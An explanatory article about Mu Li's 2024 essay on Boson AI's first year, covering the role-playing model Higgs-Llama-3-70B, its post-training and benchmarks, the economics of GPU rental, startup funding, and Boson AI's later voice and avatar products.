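# Mu Li's 2024 essay on a year of building a language-model startup

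## Mu Li, Boson AI and the essay

*创业一年，人间三年* is a 2024 essay by the machine-learning researcher Mu Li (李沐) about the first year of Boson AI, a startup in Santa Clara, California, that he co-founded in 2023. The company set out to build large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict and produce language from very large amounts of text. The title means roughly "One year of a startup, three years in the human world". It seems to play on a Chinese saying that one day in heaven lasts as long as a year on earth, so that a year of running a company counts for three ordinary ones. Li writes about raising money, getting scarce computing power, training models, finding data for them, and where a small company can earn money. He also discussed data and the price of computing power in a separate 2024 talk on language models.

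This account does not draw on the essay's text, so it attributes no opinions or figures to the essay. A search found no independent articles about the essay, so its reception in the Chinese technology press remains undocumented. Three Chinese articles about Li from November 2026 do not mention the essay: *刚刚，李沐加入Aimotion！出任联创兼CTO* (2026) from 机器之心 (Synced), *大神李沐杀入世界模型* (2026) from 新智元 (AI Era) and *李沐加盟的Aimotion，是一家什么AI公司？* (2026) from 量子位 (QbitAI). They are useful mainly as sources on his career.

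### Li before Boson AI

Li has a doctorate in computer science from Carnegie Mellon University, where his adviser was Alex Smola, later his co-founder. Much of his early research was about spreading machine learning over many computers. BibSLEIGH's bibliography page *Mu Li* lists him first on a 2014 paper about the "parameter server", which he wrote with Smola and others.

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. That paper addresses the problem that arises when the parameters and the data each become too large to fit on one machine. A parameter server divides the work between two groups of machines. The servers each store a share of the parameters, and the workers each hold a share of the data. A worker fetches the parameters it needs, uses its own data to calculate how they should change, and sends the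 changes back to the servers, which apply them.

In a big system, the fetching and sending can take more time than the arithmetic. Another of Li's 2014 papers is about mini-batches, the groups of examples from which a machine calculates each change to the model. Larger batches mean fewer messages, but the model tends to learn less from each example.

Li was also one of the founders of MXNet, a framework (a library of ready-made parts for building and training neural networks) that later became an Apache project. Minjie Wang, another of its creators, lists the 2015 paper that introduced it under ten names in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't indicate who did what. MXNet combined two styles of programming, symbolic and imperative. In the symbolic style, the programmer describes a whole calculation in advance, so the software can rearrange it to run faster. In the imperative style, code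 runs line by line, which people generally find easier to write and debug.

At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, Li rose to senior principal scientist in the AI division. By 2023 he was publishing on language models. The bibliography dblp lists several papers from that year by Li, Smola and colleagues, including one on automatic chain-of-thought prompting. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model is shown examples worked out step by step so that it will answer a new question the same way. The automatic version has the model produce these examples, which are slow to write by hand. A second paper compared ways of adapting a trained model by changing only a small part of it, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole model.

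He is more widely known in China for his teaching. According to 新智元, many Chinese programmers know him through *动手学深度学习* (*Dive into Deep Learning*), a textbook he co-wrote, and through Bilibili videos in which he reads research papers with the audience. 机器之心 reported that his technical talks had been viewed millions of times. That following probably explains why three outlets covered his job change within three days of one another.

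### Who founded the company

新智元 reports that Li and Smola started Boson AI together in 2023 and that Li is its chief technology officer. In a job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Modeling*, the company also named Smola and Li as its founders and described its business as "large language tools for interaction and entertainment".

However, an English-language profile in *Fortune*, Herrera's *How an ex-AWS scientist plans to take on OpenAI and Meta* (2026), introduces Smola as the founder and chief executive and never mentions Li. The omission seems to reflect whom the reporter interviewed rather than a dispute. SCAI's *Alex SMOLA* (2023), a biography on a Singapore government conference site, had already listed Smola as chief executive and *co*-founder in December 2023.

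Boson AI had at least one more co-founder, Shuai Zheng, who lists himself in that role from March 2023, the month after he left AWS. That date is the best available evidence for when in 2023 the company started. At Amazon, Zheng led work on training language models, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters. Smola had been a distinguished scientist at Amazon, after research posts at Yahoo and Google and a professorship at Carnegie Mellon. He had also co-founded a company called Marianas Labs in 2015.

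So the founders had little to learn about running a training job across many machines, but they no longer had Amazon's machines to use.

Zheng described Boson AI on an early version of his home page as "still in stealth mode", meaning it had not yet announced what it was making. The company has since turned mostly to voice models.

Li still works at Boson AI, but in November 2026 he also became co-founder and chief technology officer of Aimotion, a Silicon Valley company that sells AI tools for sales and marketing, mainly to the car trade. According to 量子位, he will keep the same two titles at Boson AI. The companies plan to combine Boson AI's models with Aimotion's knowledge of how people buy cars, in what they call an industrial-grade world model.

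A world model usually means a system that predicts how physical surroundings will change, such as the traffic ahead of a self-driving car, but this one would predict how customers behave. A car sale can take weeks, and a buyer who keeps asking about loans may be worried about the monthly payment or may have a rival's quote. According to 新智元, the system is meant to infer which is true, then choose whether to offer a test drive or price a trade-in first. The three articles share so much wording that they probably all follow one company announcement. They are decent evidence for Li's job titles but very weak evidence that the product will work, especially as Aimotion has yet to publish technical details.

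### How a language model gets made

The stages of building an LLM differ greatly in cost. Pretraining comes first and is usually the most expensive. The model predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of general text, and training adjusts its parameters slightly after each batch. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

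Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into one that follows instructions or does a particular job, such as playing a character in a game. It needs far less text than pretraining, but the text must be chosen much more carefully. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A company pays for pretraining once per model, but its inference costs grow with every customer.

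Nearly all of this happens on GPUs, processors first designed for computer graphics. They suit neural networks because they do a huge number of simple calculations at once. A large model needs many GPUs working together, and research like Li's on parameter servers deals with this kind of coordination.

A startup can skip pretraining by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and, within the licence, adapt. It can then spend its money on post-training and inference. Boson AI did this with its first public model, Higgs-Llama-3-70B, which it built on a base model from Meta.

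## Training and data in Boson AI's first public model

Higgs-Llama-3-70B is the best evidence of what Boson AI could build in its first year or so. *Higgs-Llama-3-70B* (2024), a listing by Featherless, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, gives the model's publication date as 5 June 2024. The model has 70 billion parameters and specialises in role-playing, or talking as a character that a user or game designer has described. It can take in about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so the character description and the conversation so far have to fit into roughly 6,000 English words.

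### From base model to character

Meta had already pretrained the base model, Llama 3 70B, so Boson AI did only the post-training. Boson AI's model card, *Higgs-Llama-3-70B*, briefly describes that work.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the replies in example conversations so that it learns to answer prompts. Boson AI used its own instruction-following and chat datasets, but the model card doesn't give their size or origin.

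Example replies are of limited use in training a model to role-play, because a character such as an innkeeper in a fantasy game could answer a stranger in many acceptable ways. Picking the better of two replies is much easier than writing the ideal one, so Boson AI next built preference pairs, each consisting of two replies to the same prompt with the better one marked. Human labellers and the company's private language models shared this work, in proportions that Boson AI did not disclose.

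Preference optimization then trains the model to favour the better reply. The usual version begins with a separate reward model, which learns to give each reply a score. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, set out the standard formula. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₀ to y₁ is

P(y₀ ≻ y₁ | x) = σ(r(x, y₀) − r(x, y₁))

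where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people actually made. The language model then learns to write replies that score well. Some methods skip the reward model and apply the same formula directly to the language model's own probabilities. Boson AI did not name the algorithm it used.

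It repeated the process several times. This helps because once the model has stopped making the mistakes in the first batch of preference pairs, it can learn little more from that batch, and someone has to judge new replies.

During this stage Boson AI also worked on the system message, a text that comes before the conversation and tells the model how to behave. In role-playing, it usually describes the character. A chat model can slip out of its role as a conversation goes on and start to sound like a helpful assistant again. Boson AI wrote that it used "a special strategy" to keep the model's behaviour in line with the system message, and that Higgs models follow their roles more closely than other instruction-tuned models. It did not explain the strategy. The model card gives no role-playing scores to support the comparison, although role-playing is the model's main purpose.

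### Scores against Meta's own version

The model card's scores measure general ability and include a comparison with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Meta's own post-trained version of the same base model. Since the two models share their pretraining, any real difference between them must come from post-training.

| Test | Higgs-Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Gap | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 63.2 | 56.2 | 7.0 | 72.6 |
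| Arena-Hard | 49.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 79.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 4.2 | 57.5 |
| MMLU | 80.8 | 80.2 | 0.6 | 87.2 |
| GPQA | 42.1 | 41.3 | 0.8 | 49.9 |
| DROP | 81.6 | 81.4 | 0.2 | 83.7 |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with four options each. MMLU-Pro has harder questions and up to ten options, so models gain less from guessing and more from working through the problem. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. DROP tests whether a model can count, add or compare things mentioned in a passage.

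Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 both use a strong language model to compare the tested model's replies with those of a fixed reference model. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins. Higgs-Llama-3-70B scored 49.6 on Arena-Hard, which puts it about level with that benchmark's reference model, an early version of GPT-4. The version of AlpacaEval that Boson AI used corrects for length, because judges tend to favour long replies.

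Most of this pattern is expected. The two models are practically tied on MMLU, GPQA and DROP, which depend heavily on knowledge and reading ability that a model gets from pretraining. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so a difference of 0.8 points is a few questions at most. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval score replies by a judge's preferences, and preference optimization trains a model for almost exactly that.

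The 7-point lead of Boson AI's model on MMLU-Pro is harder to explain, because MMLU-Pro is a test of knowledge. Perhaps post-training made the model better at working through problems step by step, which matters more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Boson AI valued the test mainly because it was new. MMLU-Pro came out after the company had finished training, and the company thought other released models had probably overfitted to it less than to MMLU. A model overfits to a test when its score improves but the underlying skill doesn't. If Meta's version had overfitted somewhat to MMLU, the gap would be wider on a new test, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

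Differences in testing may also explain some of the gaps in scores. In a footnote to the card, Boson AI said it had copied most of the scores for Meta's model from public leaderboards and from OpenAI's published results. Small differences in the wording of a prompt, or in how a program picks the final answer out of a long reply, can move a score by a few points. The larger gaps therefore suggest a real improvement but are weaker evidence of its exact size.

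GPT-4o was still well ahead on every benchmark except DROP. Boson AI's post-training closed about 43% of the gap between Meta's version and GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, but only 22% on Arena-Hard. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly useful as a record of how much a small company could improve someone else's base model in 2024.

Comparing Boson AI's model with Meta's can't show whether Boson AI's data or its method made the difference, because the two companies used different data and different methods. Separating the two effects would take a model trained with Meta's method on Boson AI's data, or with Boson AI's method on Meta's data.

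### Keeping tests out of the training data

Boson AI tried to remove benchmark data from its fine-tuning sets, including the practice examples that come with many tests, partly for commercial reasons. It wrote that data which raises benchmark scores typically does nothing for role-playing or makes it worse. This is plausible, since practice at answering multiple-choice questions teaches a model very little about playing a character.

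The precaution covered only the fine-tuning data. Public tests also get into pretraining data by accident, because people store them online with the code and other text that developers collect in bulk. Boson AI had no control over what Meta had collected. Any test questions in that data could inflate the scores of both Boson AI's model and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but this doesn't make the comparison between them unfair, since both inherited the same pretraining.

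### Testing a character

Boson AI made a test called RPBench to measure role-playing itself. In the automated version, RPBench-Auto, a language model plays the user and talks to the tested model over several turns. *RPGBENCH* (2025), a later paper on models that run whole role-playing games, groups it with a very similar test called PingPong. In an early version of the *PingPong* paper, Gusev (2024) called the resemblance surprising, since the two projects had developed independently.

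PingPong is a good guide to how reliable such tests are, because Gusev checked its results against human ratings. A "player" model receives a character description. An "interrogator" model receives a situation, such as trying to convince the character that it is a bot, and writes the user's side of the conversation. Judge models then rate each of the player's turns on whether it is in character, entertaining and fluent. Testing a model takes 64 conversations, built from eight characters and eight situations, and costs less than $3.

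The conversations have several turns because a single answer can't show whether a character forgets what it said earlier or keeps repeating a phrase. *RMTBench* (2025), a later test with 80 characters, criticises benchmarks built from isolated questions for the same reason. The interrogator also writes new questions on every run, which makes it harder for a model to have memorised good replies. This only partly prevents leakage, because Gusev put the prompts and conversations online and future models may well train on them.

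The first version of PingPong used one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as both interrogator and judge. The second averaged the ratings of two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Gusev tested whether this helped by having five people rate 250 English and 265 Russian samples. He calculated the rank correlation between the average human ratings and the judges' ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. In English, Claude alone reached 0.55 and GPT-4o alone 0.52, while their average reached 0.60. In Russian, each reached about 0.55 alone and their average reached 0.61.

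The two judges together had a correlation of 0.60, about the same as the English rater furthest from the group. That rater had a correlation of 0.61 with the group's average, which included the rater's own scores. The people didn't agree with one another very well either. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.25 for English and 0.34 for Russian. All five were native Russian speakers, which partly explains the lower English figure.

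The choice of judge still matters a great deal. When Gusev ranked eight models with six judges, some pairs of judges produced rankings that had little in common. Better models haven't solved the problem. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a role-playing test that uses three judges separately, Claude 4.6 Opus averages about 95 out of 100 with one judge and about 84 with another. The highest score came from Claude 4.6 Sonnet, a judge from the same developer. Sonnet may score its developer's models more favourably, or it may give high scores in general.

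PingPong and RPBench-Auto ranked models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.84. This offers some reassurance about RPBench-Auto, though two tests with the same design can share the same biases. PingPong penalised Claude 3 Opus for its replies, which were about twice as long as most other models', while RPBench-Auto did not. Neither test was precise enough to separate models with similar scores. PingPong's top ten models in English were within 0.15 points of one another on a five-point scale, and the margin of error for each was between 0.05 and 0.09.

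### Does data set the limit?

In his 2024 talk, Li reportedly said that data determines a model's upper limit and algorithms its lower limit. No recording or transcript has turned up to confirm the wording. The remark resembles an older saying among Chinese machine-learning practitioners that data sets the ceiling and algorithms only approach it. The idea is that training can't extract what isn't in the data, but a competent method at least ensures a decent result.

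Role-playing offers some good evidence for the first half. Ding and colleagues tested how often reward models and people prefer the same role-playing reply. Guessing would match people's choice half the time. Seventeen open models scored between 47% and 71%, and GPT-5 scored 68%. Ding's team then trained their own reward model, RoleRM, on replies that trained annotators had ranked, and it scored 88%. RoleRM started from a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, and another reward model built on the same Llama model without this data scored 65%.

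That is a large gain for a small model, and most of it probably came from the data. RoleRM had some advantage on the test, because annotators ranked its training examples by much the same criteria. Ding and colleagues also tried different ways of turning rankings into pairs, so method played some part. Still, the result suggests that Boson AI's human labellers were worth paying for. If even GPT-5 disagrees with people about a third of the time, a general-purpose model from 2024 would have been a poor substitute. Boson AI's private models may have done better if the company had trained them for the purpose.

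Other researchers have reached similar views about post-training. In the Stanford lecture *Back to the future*, Hashimoto argues that simple algorithms with the right data go quite far in teaching a model to follow instructions.

The saying that data sets the upper limit holds less well for pretraining. Lyu (2026), in *Scaling Large Language Models*, agrees that good data has become the main bottleneck there, but discusses ways around it, such as training on the same text several times or rephrasing it. If a better method gets more out of the same text, the method also helps set the upper limit. Li's claim works better as advice to a small company than as a general law. Anyone can download the same base model and read about the same algorithms, so a startup's own data is one of the few things its rivals can't copy.

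### Rote learning and general intelligence

Li also reportedly said that models were still learning by rote rather than teaching themselves, and that they were far from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The first claim is a fair description of Higgs-Llama-3-70B, which learned to predict text that people had written, then to copy example replies, then to produce what labellers preferred.

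Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, made a similar point a year later at a conference in Shanghai. He said AI was starting to reach the limits of human data and would need to keep learning from its own experience, according to China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025).

Some of that change has since happened. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer, so the model generates much of its own training material. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The problem had been open until then, so the models had no finished proof to memorise. A version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean followed a day later.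 OpenAI described the work that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

The rote-learning claim has held up poorly as a statement about what models can do, even if it was a reasonable account of how most of them learned in 2024. "Far from general intelligence" is harder to judge, since people disagree about what would count, but that proof came little more than two years after Higgs-Llama-3-70B. Role-playing has benefited less from this kind of training, because no program can check whether a model played a charming innkeeper, and a company that wants that still has to ask people.

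## Money, computing power and what a small company can sell

Herrera reported that Boson AI had raised $70 million by July 2026, about three years after it started. Its backers include the Chinese entrepreneur Su Hua and the venture arm of Temasek, a Singapore investment firm.

The money Boson AI has raised is plenty for most software startups but very little for a company that trains large models. In March 2026 Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), the new company of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion in its seed round, a startup's first large sum from investors. That was about fifteen times what Boson AI had raised in total. AMI was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). One of its investors was Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs that AI companies use, so AMI may well spend some of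 that money on Nvidia's chips.

### How many GPUs $70 million buys

Suppose, for illustration, that Boson AI spent half its money on renting GPUs. *Scaled Cognition targets customer service with low-cost voice model* (Gillin, 2026) gives a rival startup's recent figure of roughly $6,000 a month for two cloud GPUs. At about 730 hours a month, each GPU costs about $4.10 an hour.

$35,000,000 ÷ $4.10 ≈ 8.5 million GPU-hours

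A year has 8,760 hours, so the money would rent about 970 GPUs for one year, or about 325 for three. Companies that rent in bulk usually pay less. At $2 an hour, the same money would rent about 2,000 GPUs for a year.

Figures from Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese startup 01.AI, make $4.10 an hour look reasonable. In January 2025 he told the Chinese outlet LatePost that 5,000 or 10,000 GPUs cost $200 million to $300 million a year. A translation of the interview appears as Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025). If $200 million is for 5,000 GPUs and $300 million is for 10,000, each GPU costs between $3.40 and $4.60 an hour. Boson AI's entire $70 million would have paid for a cluster of that size for three or four months.

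### Renting a cluster during the shortage

In 2023, a startup with enough money might still be unable to get GPUs. After ChatGPT's success, large companies and new startups all wanted the same Nvidia chips, and supply could not keep up. Small buyers often had to combine capacity from several cloud providers.

In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness* (2024), Yi Tay, a former Google researcher who co-founded the startup Reka, wrote that the company rented several clusters, each with hundreds to thousands of chips. Some had only minor problems, while others failed every few hours and were useless. Tay called this a "hardware lottery" because it was nearly impossible to tell in advance which kind a provider would deliver. Some providers delivered months late, which could leave a customer with no time to find GPUs elsewhere.

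The GPUs could be the same model throughout, but the cables between machines, the storage, the software and the competence of the people maintaining it all differed. In a large training run, each GPU usually does its share of a calculation, and then they all exchange results before any of them can go on, so one bad cable can hold up the whole cluster. If each GPU fails once every three years on average, a cluster of 1,000 will have almost one failure a day on average.

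After a failure, the team restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and loses the work done since. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the loss. But on some of Reka's clusters, storage was so slow that saving could fail too, and some providers accidentally deleted checkpoints.

A cluster can waste money even when it keeps running. Engineers measure the share of a GPU's theoretical speed that goes into training the model. A fall from 40% to 30% raises the cost of training as much as a one-third rise in rent. Tay reported that this share differed between clusters and collapsed on some whenever a colleague moved a lot of data. Reka had to build its own monitoring and checkpointing tools, and it also installed its own file system.

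Tay was comparing this with Google, where he once accidentally left a model training for a month without a failure. He admitted that Google's hardware team may have hidden the failures from him. His account covers only one startup, but it explains why expertise in running large training jobs, which Boson AI's founders had, was so valuable in those years. Reliable clusters were hard to buy, so a small company had to be good at working with unreliable ones.

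### Better algorithms or more GPUs?

A shortage of GPUs also limits how many ideas a company can try. A large lab can test many settings on small models, keep the best, and repeat this at each larger size. Reka had too few GPUs for that, so it changed many things at once and relied on instinct, in what Tay called "Yolo" runs. He wrote that Reka needed very few trial runs to arrive at its 21-billion-parameter model, and that within a year the company had matched Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

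The final training run of a very large model can also be out of reach for a company like Boson AI. Suppose the run takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100, the Nvidia GPU that Reka used, can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40% of that speed.

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million GPU-hours

At $4.10 an hour, the cost is about $285 million. Half of Boson AI's funding would pay for about an eighth of that. Newer chips do more work per dollar, which would lower the cost, but the estimate covers only one training run and none of the experiments that come before it.

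Better algorithms make the final run cheaper, but researchers usually find them by trying many ideas, which takes a lot of GPUs. Tay's instinct came from years of experiments that Google had paid for. A startup can hire people with that kind of knowledge, but the knowledge probably goes out of date quickly. Small companies are more likely to benefit from algorithmic progress when someone else releases a better open-weight model, but their rivals can download it too.

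### Pretraining a general model

A company that pretrains its own general model has to buy thousands of GPUs and a huge amount of data, and hire scarce specialists. It then sells subscriptions to a chatbot, or access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A larger lab can undercut nearly all of this business with a better model or a lower price. API customers can switch easily because they may need to change only a few lines of code.

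01.AI tried this and then scaled back. It released Yi-Large in May 2024, but Lee concluded that the model was neither fast nor cheap, and within weeks the company dropped its plan for a bigger one. In January 2025 most of its training and infrastructure staff moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba, one of its investors, and became Alibaba employees. 01.AI kept a small team to continue pretraining smaller, cheaper models.

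Lee argued that startups could not outspend large companies. ByteDance was reportedly planning to spend $7 billion on AI models that year. He also thought that extra GPUs were bringing diminishing gains. Going from one GPU to ten might give the value of 9.5, he said, but going from 100,000 to a million might give the value of only 300,000. These numbers were illustrations, and Lee had an obvious reason to present a retreat as foresight. His financial point was stronger, because a startup that loses five or ten times its revenue each year has to keep persuading investors to cover its losses.

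Moonshot AI, the Beijing startup behind the Kimi chatbot, did persuade investors. In June 2026 it was seeking money at a valuation of $30 billion, six times its value half a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026). In July it released Kimi K3, which came close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It had hoped to raise $1 billion to $2 billion but raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, had given a valuation of $31.5 billion for the same round. The figures agree if Dina's excludes the $3.5 billion of new money. By August Moonshot was reportedly raising more at $50 billion ahead of a planned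 stock-market listing, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026).

Lee was wrong that only large companies could keep building very large models. Moonshot did so under the same chip restrictions as 01.AI, although a White House official accused it of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. But Lee was right about the cost. Moonshot funded its work by raising fifty times Boson AI's total funding in a single round.

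It is also unclear whether Moonshot's business can pay for its models. Its annualized revenue had passed $300 million by mid-June, with more than 70% coming from its API, according to TMTPost's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征* (2026). A $35 billion valuation is more than a hundred times that, though the revenue figure predates K3. Moonshot then released K3's weights for anyone to download. Other companies can therefore host the model without having paid to train it, which makes the API business harder to protect. Dina also noted that open-weight AI was still losing money.

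### Post-training for particular customers

A company that only post-trains, as Boson AI did for Higgs-Llama-3-70B, needs far fewer GPUs than one that trains a model from scratch, and mostly buys example replies and human judgements. It sells a model that does a particular job better than the base model, often along with integration into the customer's systems.

A larger lab can undercut this unintentionally, because its next general model may do the job just as well. A startup is safer if its work depends on data that only the customer has, or if the customer won't let that data leave its premises. But the startup may then end up selling its engineers' time. Lee warned that business contracts in China often paid too little for the supplier to do good work, which left both sides unhappy, and that one customer's project might be useless to the next.

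He also sensibly advised companies to stop insisting on pretraining once their own models are no better than open ones. By that standard, Boson AI was right to start from Meta's model in 2024, since its early funds could hardly have paid for a better one.

### Specialising in voice

Boson AI has since concentrated on audio. A company that specializes in audio buys recordings and expertise in sound, and sells voices or voice agents that talk to customers by phone or online. Larger labs can undercut it by adding voice to the general models they already sell.

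Voice models can be small, which helps a small company. Boson AI's *Higgs TTS 3* (2026) describes a text-to-speech model, which reads text aloud, with about 4 billion parameters. Higgs-Llama-3-70B had more than seventeen times as many. Boson AI built the speech model on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, according to SGLang's *Higgs TTS*. The company therefore still avoids paying for general pretraining.

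The model is also cheap to run. In Boson AI's tests, one H100 handling 16 requests at once produced about 62 seconds of speech every second. At $4.10 per GPU-hour, an hour of speech costs about 7 cents if the GPU is always busy. But rivals with small models can make similar savings, so low running costs may simply lead to low prices.

LMSYS's *Higgs Audio v3 TTS on SGLang-Omni* (2026) announced support for the model in June 2026, under its other name. The model can generate speech in about 100 languages, and developers can insert tags to make it whisper, laugh or sound afraid. Researchers can use it for free, and so can podcast and video makers who credit Boson AI, but a company that puts it in a product has to buy a licence. Boson AI also offers the model through an API, which its project page describes as a free preview with usage limits. The preview is a good way to attract developers,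 but it doesn't earn any money yet.

In Boson AI's own test covering 111 languages, a speech recogniser got 3.61% of its Higgs model's output wrong, against 3.63% for a rival called OmniVoice. In a test of emotional speech, a judge preferred Higgs to a baseline model 54% of the time and OmniVoice to the same baseline 61% of the time. Boson AI ran this second test without the emotion tags, so the result may understate what a developer could get from Higgs.

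### Higgs RealTime and its rivals

Boson AI's more ambitious product is Higgs RealTime, which holds a spoken conversation. Many voice agents pass each turn through a speech recogniser, a language model and a text-to-speech model, which adds delay and can lose the caller's tone of voice. A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound directly. The best ones are full-duplex, meaning they can listen while they talk, so callers can interrupt them, but this uses more GPU time.

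Alex Smola, Boson AI's chief executive, told Herrera that the company's technology was about ten times cheaper than competitors' and "very competent to use". He wants to sell it to banks, insurers, phone companies and healthcare providers. Customers can run the system in their own data centres, so they don't have to send recordings of their calls to another company. They can also train custom voice and video models. Herrera's profile doesn't name any customers or give revenue figures.

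Higgs RealTime was not yet out when that profile appeared in July 2026. Boson AI has since released it as a hosted service, and Pipecat's *Boson Higgs Realtime* explains how to connect to it. The testing company Artificial Analysis has also measured it, and the table uses results from the company's *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*.

| Model | Maker | Spoken reasoning | Conversation | Customer service | Delay | Cost per hour |
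|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs RealTime | Boson AI | 68.6% | 92.8% | 18.6% | 1.47 s | not listed |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Google | 91.7% | 96.1% | 30.1% | 1.18 s | $0.84 |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | Google | 98.3% | 94.5% | 75.0% | 0.39 s | $4.15 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | OpenAI | 90.1% | 94.9% | 74.5% | 1.34 s | $5.83 |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Mini | ElevenLabs | 75.9% | 95.8% | 46.8% | 0.62 s | $4.80 |
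| SOV-Omni-1-Mini | Salesforce | 97.0% | not listed | 47.1% | not listed | not listed |

The reasoning test uses spoken questions. The conversation score covers pauses, interruptions and small sounds such as "mm-hmm". The customer-service score is the share of simulated cases that a model resolves, averaged over three trials, according to the Chinese edition, Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*. GPT-Live-1 had extra instructions and a different simulated caller in that test, so its score isn't strictly comparable.

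Higgs RealTime handles the rhythm of conversation fairly well but is weak at the work Smola wants to sell. It resolved fewer than one in five customer-service cases, and only two of the 29 scored models did worse. Fine-tuning on a bank's own calls might improve that rate a good deal, but Boson AI hasn't yet shown that it does.

The claim about cost depends on which model Higgs RealTime is compared with. A tenth of GPT-Live-1's cost would be about 58 cents an hour, less than any paid model in the table. Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $11.44 for an older OpenAI model, GPT-Realtime-1.5. A tenth of that would be $1.14, and Gemini 3.8 Live already costs less. If calls took equally long, Higgs RealTime would cost slightly more per resolved case than Gemini 3.8 Live even at 58 cents, because it resolves fewer cases. The customer would also have to pay people to handle the unresolved ones.

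Smola may do better by selling voice models that customers control. Herrera reported that Microsoft was aiming its voice models at office work, OpenAI at app developers and Meta at its wearable devices, which leaves some room for a supplier to banks that want to run everything themselves. However, smaller companies are after the same customers. Scaled Cognition sells a text-to-speech model that customers can run on their own machines. It launched on 20 October 2026, the same day that ElevenLabs, a larger voice specialist, announced the speech-to-speech models described in Kim's *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (2026). Salesforce Sovereign Intelligence's *SOV-Omni-1-Mini* describes a voice model that Salesforce gives away under a licence that allows commercial use. That model replies in text, so a customer would need to add a text-to-speech model.

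Running a model in-house isn't always cheaper, either. Scaled Cognition charges $9 per million characters through its own API. According to Gillin, the company estimates that a customer running the model would pay about $13 per million, including GPUs, at 500 million characters a month, and less than $7 at 1.5 billion. Even the smaller volume is roughly 9,000 hours of speech. At lower volumes, a customer would mostly be paying extra for privacy.

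Although Microsoft competes with Boson AI, it offers Boson AI's speech-recognition model in its catalogue, on a page titled *bosonai-higgs-audio-v3-stt*. The listing puts the model in front of business customers that a small company would struggle to reach.

### Adding a face

Li has also presented Higgs Avatar v1, which turns a still picture into a face that talks and reacts during a live conversation. Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *Li Mu Returns to Bilibili with a Real-Time AI Avatar* lists insurance advice, sales and interview coaching among the avatar's first uses. The system makes each frame in about 16 milliseconds on one H100, and a live conversation needs a new frame every 62.5 milliseconds. Making frames one at a time, one GPU could serve only three conversations at once. It can reportedly serve eight, so the system presumably makes frames for several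 conversations together.

If a GPU costs $4.10 an hour and runs eight conversations at once, each conversation would cost about 51 cents an hour. Scaled Cognition reports that one GPU can run its voice model for 32 conversations, which would cost about 13 cents each at the same price. The two companies may be using different GPUs, but a face seems to cost several times as much to run as a voice. Both cost very little compared with a salesperson's wages, so the harder question for Boson AI is whether customers would prefer to talk to a face.
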